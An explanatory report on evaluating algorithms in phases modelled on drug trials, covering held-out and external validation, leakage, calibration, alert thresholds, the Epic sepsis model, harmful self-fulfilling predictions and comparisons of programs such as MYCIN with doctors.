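# Phased evaluation of algorithms on the model of drug trials

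## Drug trial phases and their counterparts for algorithms

Phased evaluation means testing a machine-learning system (software that derives its rules from example data) in a fixed order of studies. It starts with cheap tests that put nobody at risk and ends with trials in real work and continued checks after release. The order comes from drug development, where a company tests a new medicine on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, and the authorities keep collecting reports of harm once doctors prescribe it. Researchers in medical computing have proposed similar sequences for diagnostic programs since the 1970s. Most of the evidence still comes from medicine, but the approach applies to any algorithm whose output people act on, including programs that flag faulty code, rank cases for a public agency or answer questions in a chat.

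### The drug phases

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, its developer must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, the results of animal studies and a plan for the human trials. The FDA has 30 days to review them. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives the usual size, length and pass rate of the trials that follow.

Phase 1 tests how much of the drug people can tolerate. Between 20 and 100 volunteers, usually healthy, take it over several months while researchers adjust the dose and watch for acute side effects. For cancer drugs, the volunteers are patients with the cancer being treated. About 70% of drugs go on to the next phase.

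Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in people who have the disease and what side effects it causes. Trials involve up to several hundred patients and last from several months to two years. According to the FDA, studies of this size cannot show whether a drug is beneficial. Researchers use them to gather more safety data and to design the larger Phase 3 trial. About 33% of drugs move on to Phase 3.

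Phase 3 tests whether the drug benefits a defined group of patients, usually by comparing it with a placebo (a dummy treatment) or with the treatment they would otherwise get. It involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years, and 25–30% of drugs pass. These ranges are conventions and vary between guides. The MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet* gives an upper limit of 30,000 people for Phase 3.

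Phase 4 begins after approval and involves several thousand patients or more. It covers long-term effects and effectiveness in ordinary practice. According to *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (2022), it may also reveal new uses for the drug or groups of patients who respond differently.

The FDA's pass rates imply that of 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 70 reach Phase 2, 23 reach Phase 3, and six or seven pass it. Companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons, so these figures overstate scientific failure. Even so, at least seven in ten drugs that looked good enough in Phase 2 to justify a large, expensive trial go no further than that trial. The main lesson that people who evaluate algorithms have taken from drug trials is that a promising early result is weak evidence of benefit.

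Later phases are also needed to detect rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. A trial of n people has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of including at least one case, which is about 10% for 100 people, 26% for 300 and 95% for 3,000. If the harm affects one patient in 10,000, only large-scale use can reveal it. A trial of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including any cases, and a single case would prove little because people also fall ill without the drug.

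Two episodes helped make these lessons widely known. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. The drug caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies before its withdrawal in 1961. The US Congress responded in 1962 by requiring controlled studies of whether a drug works. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long trial showed more heart attacks and strokes among the people taking it.

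### Spiegelhalter's four phases for algorithms

In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, a 2018 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the statistician David Spiegelhalter matched the four phases of drug trials with four kinds of test for algorithms. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, he argued that organisations should try to demonstrate trustworthiness rather than increase trust. He distinguished the claims a system produces (this patient has a 16% chance of surviving) from the claims its makers make about it (it diagnoses as well as a doctor). He also noted that the qualities people usually demand of algorithms, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability, leave out impact, meaning the benefits and harms in actual use. His phases start with easier questions and work up to impact.

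A program that looks for tumours on chest X-rays would go through four phases. In Phase 1, digital testing, its developers run it on stored images with known diagnoses and count the errors. Nobody acts on the output. In Phase 2, laboratory testing, the developers compare the program's answers with those of radiologists who read the same images. Other radiologists work with the program in a test room while observers note what they misread or ignore. In Phase 3, the field trial, some doctors or hospitals get the program and others do not, preferably at random, and researchers compare what happens to the patients. In Phase 4, surveillance, the hospitals that have adopted the program keep measuring its errors, its use and any harm for as long as it runs.

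In *Should We Trust Algorithms?*, Spiegelhalter (2020) proposed the scheme for both health care and criminal justice. Others have drawn the parallel more strongly. For example, Véliz (2021) argued in *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines* that new algorithms should go through randomised trials like those the FDA supervises.

Spiegelhalter credited the staging to Stead, Haynes and colleagues (1994), who worried in *Designing Medical Informatics Research and Library-Resource Projects to Increase What Is Learned* that the computing projects of their day taught the field too little. They advised developers to state each project as a testable hypothesis, to split it into modules and test each one rigorously, and to use qualitative studies where measurement was impractical. Samra, Li and Soh (2020) reproduce the resulting framework in *G3DMS*, which describes a database for a Saudi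 genetics clinic. The five stages of development are specification, building the components, combining them, integrating them into a working system, and routine use. Evaluation progresses alongside development, from checking the specification to testing in the laboratory and then in the field, and ends with efficacy in routine use.

The vocabulary of laboratory, field and routine use grew out of the way people build software, but the idea is older. As Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021) recount in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, Shortliffe and Davis listed eight steps for medical advice programs in 1975. They put a formal performance test before a test of acceptability in a prototype "real world" setting, and required a maintenance plan at release.

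The parallel with drugs is weakest in the first phase. A Phase 1 drug trial gives people a substance that may hurt them, whereas digital testing does not expose anyone to the algorithm and in that respect resembles the laboratory and animal work done before drug trials. Some later authors have therefore numbered the stages differently.

### Rival numberings

*Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) added a Phase 0 for discovery and invention, as drug and device developers do. *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment* (You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues, 2025) was written for hospitals that install AI tools, many of which are not legally medical devices. The last column of the table follows the phase-by-phase description of that framework in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*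 (Anbil and Khot, 2026), a trade-press article. The operating threshold in the table is the score above which a system raises an alert. Drift is change over time in the data, the practice or the outcomes that alters the system's performance.

| Phase | Spiegelhalter | Park and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | User needs, data quality, building the algorithm, first accuracy tests | (none) |
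| 1 | Digital testing: performance on stored cases | Tuning for the intended setting, including the operating threshold; usability tests | Safety: planning, tests on past records or on live cases with the output hidden |
| 2 | Laboratory testing: comparison with experts, tests with users | Controlled tests by intended users; a pilot in a clinic | Efficacy: live data in the hospital, output hidden or visible to few staff |
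| 3 | Field trial: controlled trial of impact | Clinical trial against standard care | Effectiveness: use in several settings, compared with current care |
| 4 | Surveillance in routine use | Surveillance after deployment, including drift | Monitoring of performance, safety and equity; updating or removal |

All three schemes end with the same kind of phase, but their middle phases differ enough to mislead a buyer. If a vendor reports that a tool has "passed Phase 2", that could mean, on Spiegelhalter's scheme, that it matched experts on a set of test cases. On the scheme of Park and colleagues, it means that the intended users have tried the tool under controlled conditions. On that of You and colleagues, it means that the tool has run on live data in a working hospital, perhaps without any doctor seeing its output. Phase 3 varies too. Spiegelhalter and Park and colleagues envisage a controlled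 trial, whereas one of Anbil and Khot's examples is a pilot at Stanford and Mass General Brigham of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations. The pilot measured note quality and clinician burnout.

Morley and colleagues divide evaluation differently, into preclinical, exploratory, definitive and surveillance phases. Their search of the literature from 1970 to 2020 returned 6,228 results, and they sorted the 41 papers they kept by phase. The largest group dealt with the exploratory phase, in which developers establish statistical performance.

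The labels matter because readers confuse the stages. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of studies on deployed medical AI, warns of "rhetorical overcompression", its term for citing studies of very different design as though they supported identical claims about deployment. Readers then mistake an algorithm's accuracy on stored images for evidence that patients do better.

From here on, this report uses Spiegelhalter's definitions of Phases 1 to 4: digital testing, laboratory testing, field trial and surveillance. His scheme does not assume a hospital, so it fits a software team or a court as well as a clinic. But it has no separate phase for a silent trial, which runs a system on live cases while hiding its output from the people who decide. You et al. spread the silent trial over their first two phases. It belongs between laboratory testing and the field trial, because the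 cases are live but the output does not yet affect anyone.

### How algorithms differ from drugs

Unlike a drug, which acts on the body, an algorithm that gives advice acts through the person who reads it. Park and colleagues conclude that a trial should compare decision makers who have the tool with those who don't, rather than measure how the tool performs alone. Because doctors can see whether the program is switched on, blinding (hiding from participants who gets which treatment) is seldom possible, as Shortliffe (2023) notes in *Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI*.

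Shortliffe, who worked on some of the first medical advice programs, points out that a system can succeed at one institution and fail at another because their patients, physicians, finances or habits of computer use differ.

A tablet's composition stays the same after approval, but developers can retrain or update an algorithm at any time, which raises the question of what to test again. The algorithm's input data may also shift even when its code stays the same.

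Finally, evaluators can run an algorithm on live cases without exposing anyone to it, which is impossible with a drug because it has no output to inspect until a patient takes it. The numbers of people that define drug phases, such as the FDA's ranges of 20 to 100 or 300 to 3,000, therefore have no direct equivalent for algorithms. *From scanner to scalpel*, a 2026 paper on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, notes that developers may have trained an algorithm on millions of past records and still have no evidence from live use. Its framework assigns stages by criteria such as intended use, risk, the diversity of sites and whether the evaluation is retrospective, silent or live.

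### Sensitivity, specificity, randomisation and confidence intervals

Most medical algorithms either predict or classify, so evaluators score them much as they score diagnostic tests. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the algorithm flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the algorithm does not flag. Suppose an algorithm is run on 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition. If it flags 90 of those 100, its sensitivity is 90%. If it also flags 45 of the 900 others, it leaves 855 unflagged, so its specificity is 95%. The definitions also apply outside medicine. For a program that scans code, sensitivity is the share of real faults that it reports.

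Lowering the operating threshold makes the algorithm flag more people, so it detects more of those who are sick but also wrongly flags more who are healthy. *Understanding the evidence for artificial intelligence in healthcare* recommends reporting false positives and false negatives separately rather than combining them into one score, because a clinician has to judge which error is worse.

A confidence interval shows how far off a result might be because the study included a limited number of cases. Statisticians construct a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value about 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. For a proportion p observed in n cases, a common approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The sensitivity above is based on 100 sick people, so its interval runs from 84% to 96%. With 1,000 sick people and the same 90% sensitivity, it would narrow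 to 88–92%. Specificity is based on the 900 healthy people, and its interval is already about 94–96%. When a condition is rare, even a large test set can therefore give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. The interval also accounts only for chance, so it can be narrow but centered on the wrong value if the stored cases differ from the people on whom hospitals will use the algorithm.

Randomisation means letting chance decide who gets the treatment or algorithm being tested. If doctors choose, the more enthusiastic and up-to-date ones may be more likely to use the algorithm, and their patients might have done better anyway. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics, so a difference in outcome too large to be easily explained by chance is evidence that the algorithm caused it.

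Suppose a field trial randomises 2,000 patients individually, half to care with an algorithm and half to care without it, and 80 patients in the algorithm group and 100 in the other have a complication. The complication rate is 8% with the algorithm and 10% without it. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a reduction of 4.5 percentage points to an increase of 0.5, so the result is compatible with the algorithm having no effect, even though the trial is large by the standards of Phase 3.

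## Testing on held-out data and data from other places

Digital testing measures how well a finished model performs on stored cases that its developers did not use to build it. Evaluators first state the intended use and split the data so that no information leaks across the split. They then freeze the model, test it, and check its probabilities and its results in subgroups. Finally, in external validation, they repeat the test on data from a later period and from other places. A mistake at any of these steps usually makes the model look better than it is.

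### Intended use and the data split

A statement of intended use specifies which people the model will run on, when it will run, what outcome it predicts and what staff may do in response. These choices determine which stored cases make a fair test. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, give the example of models that detect structural heart disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs). An ECG is cheap and common, but confirming the disease takes an echocardiogram, an expensive ultrasound scan, so developers can test such a model only on patients who had both. The test is fair if a hospital runs the model only on patients whose doctors have already ordered an echocardiogram, and the model may spare some of them the scan. But a model used this way will not find patients whom nobody suspected of having the disease. To find them, the hospital would have to run it on everyone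 with an ECG. The disease is presumably rarer in that group, so a larger share of the alarms would be false than in the test.

Developers fit the model on one part of the data, the training set, and hold out the rest for the test. If they also need to choose between versions or settings, they should compare them on a third part, because the best score in that comparison is partly luck. When data are scarce, many developers use cross-validation instead. They divide the cases into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part once.

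The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of sick people in the held-out set, so testing for a rare condition requires a large set. At a prevalence of 2%, the set needs about 5,000 patients to include 100 who are sick.

### Leakage

Leakage means the model had access, in training or in the test, to information it would lack in real use. The simplest kind comes from splitting the data by record instead of by person. If two of a patient's three X-rays are in the training set and the third is in the test set, the model may recognise the patient. Developers also cause leakage when they use the whole data set to choose which variables to include before splitting it.

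A subtler kind of leakage occurs when an input is a consequence of the outcome. Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and one of its inputs is whether the patient is receiving antibiotics. Doctors often start antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. The model will then score well on stored records, but its warning will come after doctors have already acted. Leakage is also common outside medicine. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan, who documented in 2023 that leakage had led researchers to overstate results across the sciences that use machine learning.

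Large language models are exposed to leakage on a larger scale because developers train them on text from much of the public internet, where many test sets are also available, often with the answers. A model may then get a question right because it has effectively memorised the answer. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test leaked into the training text. If the model answers all of those correctly and 60% of the others, it will score 68%, which overstates its accuracy on unfamiliar questions by eight percentage points.

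Developers can search the training text for test questions and delete the matches, but a search for exact wording misses paraphrases, translations and forum posts that discuss the answer. Outside evaluators usually cannot see the training text. They can instead write new questions after the training data's cutoff date, keep their questions private, or change the names and numbers in old questions and see whether the score drops. A drop may mean that the model saw the old questions in training, or that the new ones are harder. Testing people on both sets helps to separate these explanations.

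### Testing a frozen model: the Titanic example

Before opening the held-out data, the developers fix the model's code, parameters, input processing and operating threshold. If they look at the test results, adjust the model and test again, the held-out data gradually become training data.

Spiegelhalter illustrated the test with a database of 1,309 passengers on the Titanic, 39% of whom survived. He split it at random into a training set (70%) and a test set (30%) and compared several methods of predicting who survived. The simplest method that did well was a classification tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about title, ticket class and family size. It sorts passengers into five groups, with estimated chances of survival from 3% to 93%.

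| Method | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classification tree | 0.806 | 0.139 |
| Averaged neural network | 0.794 | 0.142 |
| Logistic regression | 0.789 | 0.146 |
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 0.799 | 0.148 |
| Over-fitted classification tree | 0.806 | 0.150 |
| K-nearest-neighbour | 0.774 | 0.180 |
| 39% chance for everyone | 0.639 | 0.232 |

Accuracy is the share of passengers whose fate the method predicted correctly. The constant guess gets 0.639 because it predicts that everyone dies, and about 64% of the test set did. An accuracy of 0.8 is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Similarly, when only 2% of people have a condition, a program that never flags anyone is 98% accurate.

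The Brier score uses the predicted probabilities themselves. For each case, subtract the outcome y (1 if the passenger survived, 0 if not) from the predicted probability p and square the result. The score is the average over all n cases:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. If the tree gives a passenger a 16% chance of survival and he dies, he adds 0.16² = 0.026 to the sum. If he survives, he adds 0.84² = 0.706. For the constant guess, the 36.1% of test passengers who survived each add 0.61² and the 63.9% who died each add 0.39², for an average of 0.232. The Brier score can also distinguish between methods with the same accuracy. The simple tree and the over-fitted tree, which uses many more questions and so fits quirks of the training set, both have an accuracy of 0.806, but the over-fitted tree has a Brier score of 0.150, against 0.139 for the simple tree.

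The simple tree classified about seven more of the 393 passengers correctly than logistic regression did. Its accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 85%, which includes the accuracy of every other method in the table except the constant guess. But Spiegelhalter warns against comparing separate intervals, because all the methods were tested on the same passengers. It is better to compute the difference between two methods for each passenger, then the average difference and its standard error.

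He used the bootstrap to rank all the methods at once. He drew a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, so some passengers appeared several times and others not at all. He ranked the methods on that sample and repeated the process thousands of times. The simple tree, which had won the original competition, came first in 63% of the samples, a neural network in 23% and the random forest in 8%. The tree therefore had only a 63% chance of being the best. That figure applies only to these trained models. To compare the methods that produced them, an analyst would also have to resample the training data and rebuild every model each time.

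### Calibration and subgroups

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If it gives 200 patients a 30% risk, about 60 of them should have the outcome. Evaluators usually check this by sorting predictions into bands and plotting the observed frequency in each band against the predicted one. In Spiegelhalter's example, the simple tree did well on this check, but the random forest and k-nearest-neighbour were very overconfident, with probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

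The Brier score is another check on calibration. If a predicted probability p is right, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), so a calibrated model should have a Brier score close to the average of p(1 − p) over all cases. An overconfident model scores worse. The constant guess should have scored 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.238 but scored 0.232, so it was slightly too cautious.

Many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) instead of accuracy or the Brier score. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a programming error halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, but a doctor would tell a patient with a 20% risk that it was 10%.

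An average can also hide poor results for some groups. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested models on seven health data sets. In one, from 130 US hospitals, they found a gap in AUC of 0.26 between subgroups. They found similar problems in data on credit and income. Small subgroups produce wide confidence intervals, so the researchers' test can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail".

Good results in every subgroup are not enough if the model predicts the wrong thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a widely used American risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. Hospitals used it to decide which patients needed extra care, but it predicted health care spending. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them and the score understated their needs. The score still passed a check of calibration within each group, because the check compared predicted spending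 with actual spending.

### The operating threshold as a dose

The operating threshold corresponds to the dose in an early drug trial. Lowering the threshold is like raising the dose, with more false alarms as the side effect.

Suppose a model runs on 1,000 patients, and 20 of them (2%) have the condition. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, it raises 16 true alarms and misses four patients. It also raises false alarms for 10% of the 980 healthy patients, which is 98 people. Only 16 of the 114 alarms are right, so the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, is 14%. The first row below shows what a higher threshold might do, and the last row shows what a lower one might do.

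| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 97% | 12 | 8 | 29 | 29% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Low | 95% | 75% | 19 | 1 | 245 | 7% |

The best row depends on what an alarm leads to. The middle threshold produces about six false alarms for each true one, which may be acceptable if a nurse then takes another look at the patient, but not if the patient has surgery. Decision curve analysis makes this comparison systematically by calculating a model's net benefit over a range of judgements about how many false alarms one true alarm is worth.

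A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. If 10% of patients had the condition instead of 2%, the middle threshold would give 80 true alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% of alarms would be right, even though sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. In the data from 130 hospitals, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a small change in the threshold could change the decision for up to 49% of patients.

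### Later periods and other places

A random split produces training and test sets from the same hospitals, machines and years, so a good result shows only that the model works on similar cases. To learn whether it works under other conditions, evaluators run the frozen model on cases from a later period (temporal validation) and from other institutions or regions (geographical validation). Temporal validation is easier because the developers can hold back their most recent year of data, but those cases largely reflect the same local habits of testing, treatment and record-keeping.

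Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, showed how much the source of the test data can matter. They used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, with 1,513 patients who had results at four weeks. Their models used 217 variables recorded at the start to predict which patients would meet the criteria for remission. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and is 0.5 for guessing. The average score was 0.72 when they tested each model on the patients used to build it, and 0.60 in cross-validation within the same trial. When they applied each model to the four other trials, the average was 0.54, and only three of the 20 pairings did better than chance. Training on four trials together and testing on the fifth also gave 0.54.

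The setting favoured transfer, since all five trials used the same symptom scale and collected similar data under controlled conditions. Ordinary clinics would probably differ more. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may not have recorded the most useful information, or that outcomes may depend heavily on context.

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models*, attribute the failure to transfer to the ratio of variables to patients. With 217 variables and so few patients, a model can easily fit noise. They used only 33 variables and 4,634 patients from 18 trials, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.64 that held in trials not used to train the models. It was 0.67 in a further set of trials that compared drugs with each other. The failure was therefore at least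 partly a problem of sample size, but it was still an external test that revealed it. Even the better models would misclassify about a third of patients.

A model that performs poorly at a new site may be fixable by refitting it to local data. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUC fell to 0.60 in an external validation on 87,662 deliveries. Refitting raised the AUC to 0.75. But the refitted model is a new model, so the hospital needs to test it on local cases that were not used in the refitting.

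### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published an external validation covering 38,455 hospital stays over about ten months, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6 or more, the model caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

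Later accounts often misreport this result. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, write that the model identified only 7% of sepsis cases and attribute this to a decline in its performance over time. In the original study, the 7% were the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics promptly. This figure measures how much the model could have added to the care doctors were already giving. The study covered a single period, so it was not evidence of a decline.

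The disagreement with the vendor, Epic, was partly over what counted as sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise, though he says its analysis was not wrong.

Leakage was another problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. When they counted every prediction up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. Some of the drop may be because the model has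 less data early in a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each health system trains on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It performed clearly better than the first version, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. For predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

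But the results varied widely between sites. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. This threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another. If the first site had used the second one's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. At the thresholds the study set, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. They made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site.

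Results also depend on what evaluators count. The figures above treat each hospital visit as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted each score separately, only 2–4% of the high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. Staff would have to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one that was.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the output. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used, so a difference of that size between two published studies may have nothing to do with the models. The mix of patients mattered even more. With the definition that gave 0.89 overall,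 the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of all visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank them below the seriously ill, which raises the overall AUC but doesn't help doctors choose among the patients they admit.

Both studies followed TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting how researchers developed and tested a prediction model. It covers the data, data processing, performance measures and calibration. It makes a study easier to judge, but a complete report can still describe a poor model. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers following the checklist report how a model will fit into care but need not explain how that use justifies their choice of design and tests. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive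 care unit prognostic models* that researchers also need not report how a model's predictions, and the treatments that follow from them, might alter its performance.

### When an accurate prediction causes harm

Accuracy on stored cases cannot show whether anyone will act on a prediction or whether the action will help. Acting on an accurate prediction sometimes makes people worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though fast-growing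 tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When all of them get radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. The model learns to predict these rates correctly. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow group's survival, but without it only 20 of the fast group survive. The new policy keeps radiotherapy for the slow group and withdraws it from the fast group, so 20 more patients die within six months.

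The model's AUC now rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. An evaluator who tracked only the AUC would report a success. A calibration check would show that something had changed, since the model predicts 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survive. But if the developers respond by retraining the model on the new data, it will predict 20%, and the case for withholding treatment will look stronger.

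Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same spiral in intensive care. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital does not offer a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body to patients whose predicted chance is below 10%, so these patients die without it. The retrained model then predicts a 0% chance for similar patients.

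A useful model can also seem inaccurate. If it warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse and doctors prevent it, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records. The model will therefore seem less accurate the more effectively doctors respond. This means a change in accuracy after deployment doesn't by itself show whether a model helps or harms patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rise in AUC can accompany either benefit or harm, depending on who received treatment before. They also prove, for the simple case of one treatment and two groups of patients, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because outcomes in each group have stayed the same.

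One remedy is to predict each patient's outcome under each available treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would estimate that 60% of the slow group survive with or without treatment, while 40% of the fast group survive with treatment and 20% without it. The centre would then treat the fast group. These estimates ideally come from randomised trials. Developers who rely on ordinary records must assume that they have accounted for every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others.

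## Comparing the algorithm with experts and testing it with users

Laboratory testing, the second phase, combines comparisons with experts and tests with users. The comparisons get most of the publicity, but a few design decisions can determine whether the algorithm or the experts do better. Three comparisons with doctors, from 1979, 2018 and 2025, show this.

### Three comparisons with doctors

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult cases of meningitis. One came from MYCIN, five from Stanford specialists in infectious disease, and three from a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions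 rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student.

Babylon Health, a British company, offered a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms, listed possible causes and advised them where to seek care. In *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), Razzaki, Baker and colleagues compared a new version with seven general practitioners (GPs) on 100 invented cases, with other GPs playing the patients. The system listed the right diagnosis in 80.0% of cases, against an average of 83.9% for the doctors, and the researchers concluded that their accuracy was comparable. Fraser, Coiera and Wong disagreed in a letter to *The Lancet*, writing that the system might perform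 significantly worse than doctors in realistic situations, according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018).

The third comparison, Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a diagnostic game. The player gets a short summary of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals each finding only on request. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors with different roles, such as proposing diagnoses, challenging them and watching the cost. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, compared with an average of 20% for 21 practising doctors.

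### Establishing the correct answer

For some tasks, evaluators can check an algorithm's answer against what later happens. A biopsy shows whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, and a crash shows that a piece of code was faulty. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why this would not work for MYCIN's antibiotic advice. Patients can die despite the best available treatment or recover despite the wrong antibiotic, and the laboratory may later find a bacterium that no expert would have suspected. MYCIN's developers therefore counted advice as correct if experts with the same information approved of it.

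Good advice gets a mediocre score by that standard whenever the experts disagree with one another. The judges rejected 35% of MYCIN's prescriptions and 37.5% to 57.5% of each Stanford specialist's. Spiegelhalter cites the study as an example of a laboratory test revealing disagreement among experts. A later analysis of the ratings found that two judges would disagree about whether a prescription was acceptable about four times in ten. Disagreement also makes it harder to tell good prescribers from bad ones. If judges disagreed as often as they agreed, every prescriber would tend to score about 50%.

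MYCIN's developers originally wanted a majority of experts to approve its advice in at least 90% of cases before any clinic used it. In the 1979 study, no prescriber, human or computer, received majority approval in more than seven of the ten cases. MYCIN received 52 of 80 possible approvals (65%), which would have looked like a failure without ratings of the human prescribers. The best specialist received 50, and with only ten cases, that difference is too small to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists.

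The judges' own recommendations scored higher still, averaging 70% when the developers scored each judge's recommendations by the opinions of the other judges. Half of the judges beat MYCIN. The developers suspected that the form was partly responsible. It asked judges to write down their own treatment before turning the page to see the ten prescriptions, but nothing prevented them from looking first. Evaluators can avoid this problem by collecting the judges' answers before sending them anyone else's.

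Judges should also not know which answers came from the algorithm. In two earlier studies of MYCIN the judges knew, and some of their comments expressed general doubts about computers in medicine. But blinding can also distort the comparison. Razzaki and colleagues had the doctors choose diagnoses from the system's own list of conditions, so that their wording would not reveal which answers were theirs. This helped the doctors, because the right answer was always on the list, but it also kept them from giving a fuller or more nuanced answer.

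An evaluation usually needs more than one judge. In Babylon's study, one independent doctor and two GPs employed by the company rated the lists of diagnoses. The independent judge rated 83% of the system's lists at least "okay", but the two employees accepted only 52% and 53%. For the doctors compared with the system, the average scores from the same three judges were 90%, 84% and 71%. The system scored below the average doctor with every judge, but the gap ranged from 7 to 32 percentage points. Loyalty to the company does not explain the disagreement, because the employees rated the system lower than the independent judge did.

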